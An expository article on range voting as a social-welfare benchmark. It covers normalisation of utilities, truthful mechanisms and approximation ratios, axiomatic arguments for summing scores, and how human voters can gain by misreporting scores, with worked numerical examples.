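# Range voting as a benchmark for social welfare, and the problem of strategic voters

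## Range voting, utilities and truthful mechanisms

Range voting is a method for electing one winner from a list of candidates, which may be people, policies or dates for a meeting. Every voter gives every candidate a score on a fixed numerical scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Gymnastics judges and customers who award stars on a shopping site do something close to range voting. Voting theorists care about the method because, if each score honestly measures how much a voter values a candidate's victory and all the voters measure on a common scale, the winner is the candidate with the greatest total value to the voters. But voters can sometimes get a better result for themselves by giving false scores.

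### The rule and its names

Suppose there are m candidates and n voters. A ballot is a list of m numbers, one for each candidate. A voter may give each candidate any score on the scale, regardless of the scores given to the others, so three candidates may get the top score, or none. Plurality voting lets a voter support only one candidate, and cumulative voting gives each voter a fixed number of points to divide among the candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines the range voting winner as the candidate with the highest average score instead of the highest total, which makes no difference as long as every voter scores every candidate.

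The choice of end points is a convention. *Range voting* (Smith, 2000) uses scores from −1 to +1, while much of the later theory uses 0 to 1. The choice of which scores to permit in between matters more. Approval voting, in which a voter either approves or does not approve each candidate, is range voting with only the scores 0 and 1. In Smith's geometric picture, the permitted range ballots fill a cube with one dimension per candidate, and the approval ballots are its corners.

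Range voting has several names, and writers use them inconsistently. "Score voting" is a common one. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, used "utilitarian voting" for all rules that add up freely chosen scores and "evaluative voting" only for the scale −1, 0, 1, though other writers use "evaluative voting" for numerical scales in general. *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014) also lists "scoring-based voting", "average voting", "utility voting" and "ratings summation".

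### Utilities, welfare and honest ballots

A utility is a number that measures how much a voter values a candidate's victory. Such numbers are usually interpreted using John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, in which utilities describe a person's preferences between lotteries. A lottery over candidates gives each of them a probability of winning. Its expected utility is the average of the candidates' utilities, weighted by those probabilities, and the voter prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

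Suppose a voter's utilities are 1 for the best candidate, 0 for the worst and 0.7 for a middle candidate. This voter is indifferent between having the middle candidate for certain and a gamble that elects the best candidate with probability 0.7 and the worst with probability 0.3. The utilities therefore record how close the middle candidate is to the best in the voter's view, while a ranking would record only their order.

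A voter's preferences between lotteries determine their utilities only up to a choice of zero point and unit. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the preferences unchanged. Adding up the utilities of different voters therefore requires a common scale. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2018) uses unit-range normalisation, which gives each voter's worst candidate 0 and their best 1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) uses another common choice, unit-sum normalisation, in which each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The two normalisations can favour different candidates. Utilities below are unit-range unless stated otherwise.

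With the scale settled, the social welfare of candidate j is the sum of the voters' utilities for j:

W(j) = u₁(j) + u₂(j) + … + uₙ(j)

Here uᵢ(j) stands for voter i's utility for candidate j. The welfare of a lottery is its expected welfare.

A ballot is sincere if its scores equal the voter's normalised utilities. *On the Manipulability of Voting Systems* (2012) uses essentially this definition. A strategic ballot is the one the voter expects to lead to the best outcome, given what the voter knows or guesses about everyone else. A strategic voter will therefore cast a sincere ballot when no other ballot does better.

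### Three voters and three candidates

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use a small example with three voters and the candidates A, B and C in one of their proofs. The utilities are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

If all three cast sincere ballots, range voting elects A with 2.3 points. A is nobody's favourite, and two of the three voters prefer B to A. B would win under plurality voting and in a majority vote between the two. The case for A depends on how much each voter has at stake: if A is chosen instead of B, voter 1 loses only 0.3 and voter 2 only 0.2, while voter 3 gains 0.8. This justifies choosing A if the aim is to maximise the sum of utilities, but it will not persuade somebody who thinks that a majority should simply get its way.

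The rankings alone could not have identified A as the best candidate. Voters 1 and 2 rank B first, A second and C third; voter 3 ranks C first, A second and B third. If every voter's utility for A were lowered to 0.1, the rankings would not change, but A's total would drop to 0.3 while B's stayed at 2. With these rankings, A has the highest welfare only when the three voters' utilities for A add up to more than 2.

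The same middle scores leave an opening for voter 1, who prefers B and can get B elected by understating the score for A.

### Mechanisms and truthfulness

A mechanism is a rule that turns ballots into a winner, or into a lottery over candidates. An ordinal mechanism, such as plurality voting, uses only each voter's ranking, so replacing a ballot with another that ranks the candidates in the same order never changes the result. A cardinal mechanism may also use the scores voters give the candidates. *The distortion of distributed voting* (2019) calls range voting the most prominent rule of this kind.

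A mechanism is truthful if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever the other voters report. In symbols, let J be the mechanism, uᵢ voter i's true utilities, v any false report and r any set of ballots from the other voters. Then J is truthful if, in every such case,

E[uᵢ(J(uᵢ, r))] ≥ E[uᵢ(J(v, r))]

E is the expected value over any random draws the mechanism makes. If the mechanism involves no chance, the inequality just compares the voter's utilities for two winners. If it does, the condition is called truthfulness in expectation, because the guarantee applies to the voter's average utility before the draw. It therefore assumes that voters care about expected utility, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Much of the literature uses the word "strategyproof" for the same idea. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible set of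 other ballots. But when it does hold, voters don't need to consult opinion polls or guess what others will do.

One simple truthful mechanism is random favourite, which draws one ballot at random and elects its top candidate. A ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and then its top candidate wins, so voters can only hurt themselves by naming anyone but their true favourite.

### Measuring the loss of welfare

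In the three-voter example, random favourite elects B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, and never elects A. Its expected welfare is (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 1), or about 1.67, which is 72% of A's welfare of 2.3. A mechanism that ignores the ballots and draws one of the three candidates at random does slightly better here, with an expected welfare of about 1.77, or 77% of A's.

That comparison would come out differently for other voters, so a single profile (a complete set of utilities, one list per voter) is a poor basis for judging a mechanism. The approximation ratio takes the worst case over all of them:

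ratio(J) = the lowest value, over all profiles, of (expected welfare of J) / (welfare of the best candidate)

The strict definition uses the infimum, the greatest lower bound, because a mechanism may approach its worst value without reaching it. A ratio of 1 is perfect. The three-voter example proves that random favourite's approximation ratio is at most 0.72, but does not show how much lower it is. A worst-case measure requires no assumptions about which electorates are likely, but the drawback is that a contrived profile that may never occur in practice can determine a mechanism's score.

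Many papers report the inverse of this fraction, called distortion. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the term in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006). A distortion of α guarantees at least a 1/α share of the best possible welfare (*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, 2026), so a distortion of 4 corresponds to an approximation ratio of 0.25.

The two terms are usually used for different problems. In the survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, the loss comes from missing information, because voters report their rankings honestly but the rule has no access to the utilities behind them. The worst case is then taken over all utilities that fit the observed rankings, and *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses the same definition. For truthful mechanisms, the loss comes from incentives. The ballots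 may contain full scores, but the mechanism can use them only in ways that give no voter a reason to lie.

The rankings in the three-voter example show how the first kind of loss arises. B's welfare is 2 and C's is 1 whatever the middle utilities are, while A's can lie anywhere between 0 and 3. If a rule elects B, the best candidate's welfare is at most 1.5 times the winner's. That ratio can reach 3 if the rule elects C, and it has no limit if the rule elects A, because all three voters might give their second choice a utility close to 0. B is therefore the safest choice for a rule that uses only the rankings, even though A is the best candidate with the utilities given in the example.

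### Why two candidates pose no problem

With two candidates and unit-range normalisation, a voter who prefers one candidate has utility 1 for that candidate and 0 for the other. A sincere range ballot is therefore a vote for the favourite, and range voting becomes a majority vote. Each candidate's total is the number of voters who prefer them, so the winner has the highest social welfare and majority vote has an approximation ratio of 1. It is also truthful, because a voter can misreport only by moving their support to the candidate they like less.

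This result depends on the normalisation. Anshelevich and colleagues give an example with two outcomes, a and b, and unit-sum utilities. Half the voters slightly prefer a, with utilities of about 1/2 for each outcome. The other half have utility 1 for b and 0 for a. A majority vote is tied, so the rule may elect a, whose welfare is about n/4, when b's is about 3n/4, a loss of a factor of 3. Unit-range normalisation would change the first half's utilities to 1 for a and 0 for b, and the two outcomes would then have equal welfare. With two candidates, unit-range normalisation treats every voter who has a preference as caring equally strongly, which is largely why the case is so easy.

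The difficulty starts with three candidates, because each voter then has a middle candidate whose utility can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the voter knows this utility, and it can determine which candidate is best for the voters as a whole, as it does in the three-voter example.

### The benchmark question

In 2013, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen asked how close a truthful mechanism's approximation ratio can come to 1. Range voting has a ratio of 1 "by construction", as they put it, if the ballots are sincere, but it is not truthful, so there is no guarantee that they will be. Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, makes range voting's role as the benchmark explicit by using the welfare of its winner on sincere ballots as the denominator of the ratio. The value is the same, since that winner is the candidate with the highest welfare.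 Lee also allows a voter to value two candidates equally, which Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mostly exclude for convenience.

The general approach comes from Procaccia and Tennenholtz's *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, which first appeared at a conference in 2009. They proposed accepting a somewhat worse outcome to obtain truthfulness without payments, and measuring the loss by the approximation ratio.

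Their case study was placing a public facility, such as a library, along a street, a setting with enough structure for good truthful mechanisms to exist. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen applied the method to elections in which voters may have any preferences. As far as they knew, nobody had asked the question for social welfare before, and they suggest this may be because elections have no common unit of utility. Where money is available, it is natural to express everyone's utilities in dollars and add them up. They concede that adding utilities after rescaling each voter's to run from 0 to 1 is "arguably ad hoc". Their main defence is that range voting already aims to maximise exactly this sum, at least when its designers can hope for honest ballots.

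## When the highest total score is the highest total welfare

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's defence of summing rescaled utilities is enough for choosing a benchmark, but it does not show that the sum is the right quantity for range voting to maximize. It is circular to cite range voting as evidence for the sum and then the sum as evidence for range voting.

The claim that the highest total score identifies the best candidate for the voters therefore needs its own argument. The usual argument assumes that voters have cardinal utilities, so that the sizes of the gaps between candidates are meaningful as well as their order. It also assumes that sincere ballots put everyone's utilities on one scale and that adding is the right way to combine them. Most of the difficulty comes from a further assumption, that one person's gaps can be compared with another's.

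### The need for a common unit

Suppose each candidate's victory would bring each voter a definite benefit, in a unit that is the same for everyone. Write gᵢ(j) for voter i's benefit from candidate j. An honest voter who uses a private scale gives the scores

sᵢ(j) = aᵢ gᵢ(j) + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0

Candidate j's total is the sum of the terms aᵢ gᵢ(j) plus the sum of the constants bᵢ. The constants add the same amount to every candidate's total and cannot affect the winner, so voters do not have to agree on a zero point. If they share a unit, so that all the aᵢ are equal, the candidate with the highest total score also brings the highest total benefit. Otherwise range voting maximises a weighted sum of benefits, in which voters with a larger aᵢ count for more.

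Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does not fix this unit, and the choice of unit can change the winner. In the three-voter example, multiplying voter 1's utilities by 3 gives 2.1 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. These numbers describe the same preferences, but the totals become 3.7 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, so B wins instead of A.

Some economists also dispute whether these utilities measure benefit at all. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, describe a criticism that Amartya Sen made in 1976 and Weymark later formalised. The theory's axioms only restrict how a person orders lotteries. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are a convenient way to represent that order, but any increasing transformation of them represents it equally well. A voter who gives the middle candidate 0.7 may think that candidate nearly as good as the best one, or may dislike gambling.

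Karni and Weymark respond by making the link a value judgement. They measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another as a difference in probability, namely how much extra chance of their best outcome, instead of their worst, the preferred lottery is worth to them. They then assume that equal differences matter equally, whoever has them. This gives the sum a clear meaning, but only for people who accept the value judgement.

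Smith's reason for fixing the scale was more practical. In what Smith called "utility voting", voters can give any number as their utility for each candidate. This would work perfectly if voters were honest and shared a unit, but a single voter could decide the election by claiming an enormous utility. "Scaled utility voting" limits each voter's influence by having them give +1 to their best candidate, −1 to their worst, and proportional scores in between to the rest. Smith noted that honest scaled voting elects the best candidate for society if every voter's true utilities for their best and worst candidates differ by 2, so that nobody has to rescale. By the formula above, any other gap works too if it is the same for everyone, so scaled voting assumes that all voters have the same amount at stake.

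Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen concede in a footnote that it is not completely clear whether voters in range voting are meant to scale their ballots in this way. They answer that an instruction to score candidates from 0 to 1 makes no sense without some guidance on what the end points mean, and that theirs is the most natural guidance they can imagine. The wording of the instructions matters because a voter who dislikes all the candidates and gives none of them more than 0.5 has at most half the influence of a voter who uses the whole scale.

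### Unit-range against unit-sum

Voters who follow the instructions exactly can still produce different winners under different normalisations. Suppose two voters have utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B and C, while three voters have utilities of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.9 for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-range total | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Unit-sum total | 2 | 1.58 | 1.42 |

Unit-range normalisation doesn't change these numbers, and B wins. Under unit-sum normalisation, the three voters each divide a total of 1 between the two candidates they like, giving B 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and C about 0.47. A's two supporters still give A a full point each, so A wins.

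Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects researchers' reasons for normalising. One is fairness, since giving every voter a utility of 1 to spread over the candidates resembles giving everyone one vote and an equal say. The example casts doubt on this resemblance. If C withdraws, each of the three voters gives B a full point and B beats A by 3 to 2. When C runs, the majority loses only because it likes two candidates, as happens with vote-splitting under plurality voting.

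Unit-sum normalisation also needs a zero point, which preferences between lotteries do not provide. Adding 1 to each of the three voters' utilities gives 1 for A, 2 for B and 1.9 for C, which normalise to about 0.20, 0.41 and 0.39. The preferences are the same, but the gap between A and B has shrunk from 0.53 to 0.20. Unit-sum normalisation therefore needs a further convention, such as giving the worst candidate 0. Unit-range normalisation fixes both the zero point and the unit, so it seems the better choice if we know only the voters' preferences between lotteries. The welfare guarantees possible for truthful mechanisms also differ between the two normalisations.

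### What normalising leaves out

Normalising discards differences in how much the election matters to different voters. Suppose a town must choose between routes A and B for a road. Two residents would each gain 1 from route B, and a third would lose 10 because it runs through their house. Route A is better by 8 in total, but after unit-range normalisation B wins by 2 to 1.

One reply is that nobody can check such claims from a ballot. Aziz lists this among the reasons for normalising, since people could otherwise gain influence by scaling up their reported utilities. That is a good reason not to use raw utilities on ballots, but the normalised sum still doesn't measure welfare, because the resident of the house really does lose more.

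Karni and Weymark offer an ethical reply. Their measure treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. Following the economist Lionel Robbins, they base this on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". There is some case for not giving extra weight to people who feel everything intensely. But the resident in the example has more at stake in this decision even if their capacity for well-being is ordinary, and the principle of equal capacity gives no reason to ignore that.

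A third reply is statistical. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, showed that a large population with certain statistical regularities can often find an optimal or nearly optimal candidate even from very noisy comparisons of welfare between people. In a simple case, where the amount at stake for a voter is unrelated to which candidates they prefer, the errors from normalising roughly cancel, and the normalised total is close to a fixed multiple of the true one. The errors do not cancel if the voters with the most at stake are mostly on one side, which is likely when a policy puts a heavy burden on a few people.

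Aziz also proposes a guarantee that doesn't require comparing one voter's utility with another's. A candidate j is α-Pareto optimal, for some α between 0 and 1, if no other candidate k has α·uᵢ(k) at least equal to uᵢ(j) for every voter i and greater for at least one. If j achieves a share α of the best possible normalised welfare, then j is α-Pareto optimal. Otherwise, adding the inequalities across voters would give α·W(k) > W(j) for some k, which contradicts the assumption about j's share. Multiplying any voter's utilities by a positive number preserves the inequalities, so the conclusion holds for any choice of units.

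The proof is sound, but the guarantee is very weak in elections. Any candidate who is some voter's sole favourite is α-Pareto optimal, because no other candidate can give that voter as much welfare. In the three-voter example, B and C are both α-Pareto optimal, although they produce very different levels of welfare.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi tried to derive a sum of utilities from weaker assumptions. Karni and Weymark state a version of the resulting theorem. Every individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so do the social preferences, which belong to an observer who ranks lotteries on society's behalf. The observer also respects a strong Pareto condition: if everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does the observer, and if somebody strictly prefers p, the observer strictly prefers it too. Under these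 assumptions, social utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

v₀(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

The weights w can all be positive, and c is a constant.

A proof by Peitler and Schlag (2024) in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* shows why the observer adds utilities. Suppose that, for every individual, the utility of option d equals the utility of a plus that of b minus that of c. Then everyone is indifferent between an even chance of a or b and an even chance of c or d. By the Pareto condition, the observer must be indifferent too, so the observer's utilities satisfy the same equation. Because this holds for every such relation, the observer's utilities must be a linear combination of the individuals'.

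The theorem does not fix the weights. In the three-voter example, A wins with equal weights, B wins with weights of 3, 1 and 1, and C wins by 8 to 7.9 with weights of 1, 1 and 8. All three sets satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that the weights may even depend on what people want. An observer could give almost no weight to people with "bad taste", or extra weight to people with unusual preferences.

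Harsanyi's theorem also depends on the assumption that social preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Peitler and Schlag mention work by Yves Sprumont that drops this assumption and arrives at a relative egalitarian rule instead. The theorem therefore supports adding utilities if one thinks that society should handle risk as a rational individual would, but it does not solve the problem of the common unit.

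### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weight. Range voting with sincere ballots therefore elects the candidate that relative utilitarianism ranks highest. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the principle from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual preferences into a complete and transitive social ranking can respect unanimous preferences, avoid a dictator and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this last condition, the choice from a set of options may not depend on people's preferences about options outside it.

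Using cardinal utilities is not enough to avoid Arrow's result. Börgers and Choo cite Sen's proof that it still holds when individuals have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. One of Arrow's conditions must also be weakened, and Dhillon and Mertens chose independence, mainly by dropping its requirement that social preferences ignore how intense individual preferences are.

Börgers and Choo gave a simpler derivation. They consider the rate at which a social planner would trade one person's chance of getting their best option instead of their worst for another person's. Besides a Pareto condition, they use three axioms. Separability makes the rate depend only on those two people's preferences, which rules out extra weight for unusual views. Invariance keeps the rate fixed when people change their minds only about redundant options, those that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery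 over the rest. This rules out the penalty for bad taste. Anonymity requires the planner to treat everyone alike. Together the axioms fix the rate at 1, so everybody's unit-range utilities count equally.

Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, derived the same principle from an axiom about combining the preferences of subgroups. Börgers and Choo found errors in both the statement and the proof of the main result, and did not know whether anyone could repair them. They also found a less serious error in Dhillon and Mertens's own paper, where an example disproves a side remark about how two of the conditions are related.

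Karni and Weymark need only a single set of individual preferences. They add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's conditions. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everybody else is indifferent, society must be indifferent too. The weights must then be equal, because one person's weighted gain has to cancel the other's weighted loss. But they measure strength on the unit-range scale, so the axiom already includes a comparison between people. They acknowledge this and call their arguments for the measure "contentious".

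These theorems fit elections poorly. Karni and Weymark, like Börgers and Choo, assume that for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. The assumption fails whenever two people have identical preferences, and it requires more options than people. Börgers and Choo's proof needs more than six times as many options as people, which they find reasonable because there are probably more possible income tax codes than American citizens. An election usually has a handful of candidates and thousands of voters, many of whom have identical preferences. The theorems support relative utilitarianism as a general principle for societies with very many options, so applying it to an ordinary ballot is an extrapolation.

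### How a losing candidate can change the winner

When voters rescale their utilities to the candidates on the ballot, the withdrawal of a losing candidate can change the winner. In the three-voter example, A wins with 2.3 points and C comes last with 1. If C withdraws and the voters rescale their utilities to the two remaining candidates, voters 1 and 2 give 1 point to B and 0 to A, while voter 3 does the reverse. B then wins by 2 to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

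The same can happen with a candidate whom everybody ranks last. If only A and B are running, and two voters prefer B while one prefers A, B wins by 2 to 1. Then candidate D enters. The first two voters consider D a disaster and A almost as good as B, so they now give B 1, A 0.9 and D 0. The third voter finds B nearly as bad as D and gives A 1, B 0.1 and D 0. The totals are 2.8 for A, 2.1 for B and 0 for D, so adding D has made A the winner. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Arrow's 1951 book. It proposes a measure that would ignore D, because it scales utilities only over the Pareto frontier, the options where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

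Range voting does not have this problem if the scores stay fixed. A beats B by 2.3 to 2 whether or not C is on the ballot. Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, states this property as an axiom: changes in the other candidates' scores cannot reverse the choice between two candidates. Range voting satisfies the axiom, but a rule that rescales each submitted ballot does not. Macé doubts that such a rule is appropriate, because the ballot already gives voters a common scale. But voters still have to decide what 0 and 1 mean. If they use the worst and best candidates on the ballot, their sincere scores will change with the list of candidates.

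Voters could instead scale their scores to a wider set of possibilities, such as every politician who might plausibly stand. Peitler and Schlag distinguish Arrow's independence condition from what they call menu independence, under which removing options does not change how society ranks the others. Scaling to the options on offer satisfies Arrow's condition but violates menu independence, while scaling to all possible options satisfies menu independence but violates Arrow's condition. Peitler and Schlag prove that each method is the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms if there are at least 2n + 4 possible options.

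They also argue that information about other options can be relevant, using an example from Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, because they get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness that would be cured under y but not under x. If we compare only x and y, x has a majority of four to one. If we also include cases in which each of the other children dies, we see that the four children's preference for x is tiny. Similarly, candidate D's presence in the election above reveals that two of the voters care little about the choice between A and B.

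That is a fair defence of letting other options influence the scale. It is less convincing as a defence of basing the scale on whichever candidates stand, since B's opponents could then win by nominating D. A wider scale avoids this. It also restores some of the differences in intensity that unit-range normalisation removes, because a voter who finds all the candidates mediocre would use only a small part of the scale. But that voter would have to accept less influence on the result.

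### Why add the scores?

Scores on a common scale can still be combined in different ways. Majority Judgment, a method by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, compares the candidates' median grades. The leximin rule compares their lowest scores, then the next lowest if those are equal, and so on. In the three-voter example, the median scores are 0.8 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so B wins by median. A wins under leximin because its lowest score is 0.7, while the lowest score for both B and C is 0.

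Macé derives the sum from six axioms for comparing two candidates, x and y, on the basis of their scores between 0 and 1:

- Anonymity: it does not matter which voter gave which scores.
- Strong Pareto: x ranks above y if no voter scores x lower and at least one scores x higher.
- Continuity: very small changes in the scores do not abruptly reverse a strict ranking.
- Separability: a voter who gives x and y the same score does not affect their ranking, whatever that score is.
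- Contraction invariance: if x and y are tied, they remain tied after multiplying all their scores by the same number between 0 and 1.
- Symmetry invariance: if x and y are tied, they remain tied after replacing every score s by 1 − s.

With at least three voters, a rule satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability exactly when it adds up val(s) over the voters, where s is a voter's score and val is a continuous, increasing function. Macé recovers this function by repeated halving. Macé sets val(0) = 0 and val(1) = 1, then finds the score h for which two voters giving h are worth as much as one giving 0 and one giving 1, so val(h) = 1/2.

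The two invariance axioms make val a straight line. Suppose two scores of h are worth as much as a 0 and a 1. By symmetry, two scores of 1 − h are also worth as much as a 0 and a 1, so h must equal 1/2. Multiplying all these scores by 1/2 then shows that two scores of 1/4 are worth as much as a 0 and a 1/2, so val(1/4) = 1/4. Repeating this fixes val at every fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, and continuity fixes it everywhere else.

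Whether we accept these last axioms can affect who wins an election. Adding up the squares of the scores satisfies all of Macé's axioms except symmetry invariance. In the three-voter example, it gives A 1.77, B 2 and C 1, so B wins. Symmetry invariance is natural if a score of 0.7 for a candidate is also a score of 0.3 against them, but someone who thinks strong enthusiasm deserves extra weight has no obvious reason to accept it.

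Supporters of the other methods would have to give up at least one of the axioms. Majority Judgment violates separability. In Macé's example, one voter grades x Good and y Very Good, and another grades x Poor and y Very Poor. If a third voter grades both Excellent, y has the better median, but if that voter rejects both, x does. It is hard to see why a voter who is indifferent between two candidates should decide between them. Leximin satisfies separability but not continuity, because it gives absolute priority to the lowest score. A committed egalitarian might be willing to give up continuity.

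Pivato (2014), in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, uses different axioms, which allow the number of voters to vary. The web page *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting* explains them in plain language. Besides anonymity and equal treatment of the candidates, Pivato requires reinforcement, which means that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same result, the combined group must choose it too. The overwhelming majority axiom requires that a group's choice prevail if enough copies of the group join the electorate, with the other voters at most breaking ties. Pivato also rules out "minority overrides", in which a single voter can always change the outcome. This excludes Smith's unscaled utility voting.

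Range voting is the most expressive rule that satisfies these conditions. One rule is at least as expressive as another if it allows every ballot the other allows and gives the same results when voters use only those ballots. Range voting is at least as expressive as approval voting.

Pivato's theorem is a good argument for letting voters use a full scale, but it does not determine what the scores mean. As Macé points out, it identifies range voting only up to equivalence, and the equivalent rules include every rule that adds up val(s), where s is a score and val is some suitable function. A rule that adds up the squares of the scores is equivalent in this sense, because voters can express the same opinions by writing different numbers. Macé's own theorem distinguishes the two rules but assumes that voters fill in their ballots sincerely. Neither theorem involves utilities, and the axioms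 would support adding up the scores even if every voter had lied.

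## How a voter gains by misreporting scores

In the three-voter example, voter 1 can change the winner by misreporting one score. Voter 1 prefers B, with utilities of 0.7 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but A wins when everyone votes sincerely. If voter 1 lowers A's score from 0.7 to 0 and the others stay sincere, the totals become 1.6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and B wins. Voter 1 gains 0.3 in utility, while welfare falls from 2.3 to 2.

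A smaller lie would also have worked. The other two voters give A 1.6 points between them, so B wins if voter 1 gives A anything below 0.4. Voter 3 has the most at stake in the choice between A and B but cannot undo the original lie. Raising A from 0.8 to the maximum of 1 brings A's total only to 1.8, short of B's 2, and voter 3 already gives B nothing.

This manipulation is easy because voter 1 knows the other ballots. Most voters have only a rough idea of how others will vote, so they have to weigh the ways their ballot might change the result.

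### What a point is worth

Let U(a) be the voter's utility for candidate a, and x(a) the score the voter gives a. The ballot can affect the result only if two candidates are nearly tied for first place on the other ballots. Suppose b is slightly ahead of a on those ballots. The voter can then make candidate a the winner if x(a) − x(b) is greater than b's lead.

Smith's 2000 paper assumes that the chance of a lead smaller than some small gap is proportional to the size of the gap. Let P(a,b) be the constant of proportionality, which measures how likely a near-tie between a and b is. The ballot then changes the winner from b to a with probability P(a,b) × (x(a) − x(b)), and the voter gains U(a) − U(b) when it does. If b gets the higher score, both differences change sign and their product still gives the correct gain. Ignoring near-ties between three or more candidates, the voter should therefore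 maximise the following sum over all pairs of candidates:

Σ (U(a) − U(b)) × (x(a) − x(b)) × P(a,b)

This sum is linear in each score. Collecting the terms that contain x(a) gives x(a) multiplied by

V(a) = Σ (U(a) − U(b)) × P(a,b), summed over every other candidate b

Samuel Merrill calls V(a) the candidate's strategic value, according to LeGrand's *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting* (2008). If V(a) is positive, each extra point for a helps the voter by the same amount, so the voter should give a the maximum score. If V(a) is negative, the voter should give a the minimum. If it is zero, the score makes no difference. At least one best ballot therefore uses only the maximum and minimum scores, like an approval ballot.

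V(a) is positive when the voter likes a more than the weighted average of the other candidates, where each candidate's weight is the chance of a near-tie with a. For voter 1,

V(A) = 0.7 × P(A,C) − 0.3 × P(A,B)

Voter 1 should give A 0 if a near-tie between A and B is more than 7/3 times as likely as one between A and C. If the ratio is below 7/3, voter 1 should give A 1 to help keep C from winning. A true utility of 0.7 can therefore lead to a score of either 0 or 1, depending on how likely the voter thinks each near-tie is.

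### Using the polls

A voter who knows nothing about the race might treat all near-ties as equally likely. With m candidates, V(a) is then proportional to m × U(a) minus the sum of all utilities. This is positive when a's utility is above the voter's average, so the voter gives the maximum score to every above-average candidate and the minimum to the rest. Voter 1's average is about 0.57, so under this rule Voter 1 gives A a 1.

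Smith also derived a rule for voters who have seen a poll. It relies on how quickly the chance of a tie falls in a large electorate when one candidate is even slightly favoured. With about a million voters and two candidates, a vote has about a 1 in 1,671 chance of mattering if everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. If the coin favours one candidate by 51 to 49, the chance is about 10⁻⁹⁰. Some near-ties are therefore so much more likely than others that a voter can score the candidates one at a time, in order of their chances of winning.

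Under Smith's moving-average rule, the voter gives the maximum score to the preferred front-runner and the minimum to the other. The voter then goes down the poll and gives each remaining candidate the maximum if that candidate's utility is above the average utility of the candidates already scored, and the minimum otherwise. The derivation assumes a very large electorate and an honest poll, from which the voter infers a normal distribution for the final totals. It also assumes that the candidates' totals have equal variances and are uncorrelated, and that a trailing candidate who ties for first place is equally likely to tie with any of the stronger candidates.

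Consider five candidates with utilities of 3, 9, 1, 5 and 0, listed in poll order:

- Candidate 2 gets the maximum and candidate 1 the minimum, because 9 is greater than 3.
- Candidate 3's utility of 1 is below the average of 3 and 9, which is 6, so candidate 3 gets the minimum.
- Candidate 4's utility of 5 is above the average of 3, 9 and 1, which is about 4.33, so candidate 4 gets the maximum.
- Candidate 5's utility of 0 is below the average of the first four, which is 4.5, so candidate 5 gets the minimum.

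The ballot is (min, max, min, max, min). Smith used these utilities to illustrate the Borda count, in which the voter must give out 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The same procedure leads to the ballot (0, 4, 1, 3, 2), which gives the voter's least favourite candidate more points than the poll leader. A range voter never has to do this, because they can give the minimum to more than one candidate.

The enormous differences between the chances of different ties depend on treating each voter's probabilities as known. Smith calculates that if the coin's bias is instead unknown, and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of affecting the result is 1/n for an odd number of voters n. Real polls leave a good deal of uncertainty about the candidates' support, so the chances of different ties may be close enough that the voter has to weigh them all. In that case the general formula still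 applies, but going through the candidates one at a time is only an approximation.

### The leader rule

Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, proposed a simpler rule for approval voting, which also works for choosing between the highest and lowest scores in range voting. The voter needs to identify only the leader, who is most likely to win, and the challenger, who is most likely to overtake the leader. The voter approves everyone they prefer to the leader and no one they like less than the leader. They approve the leader only if they prefer the leader to the challenger.

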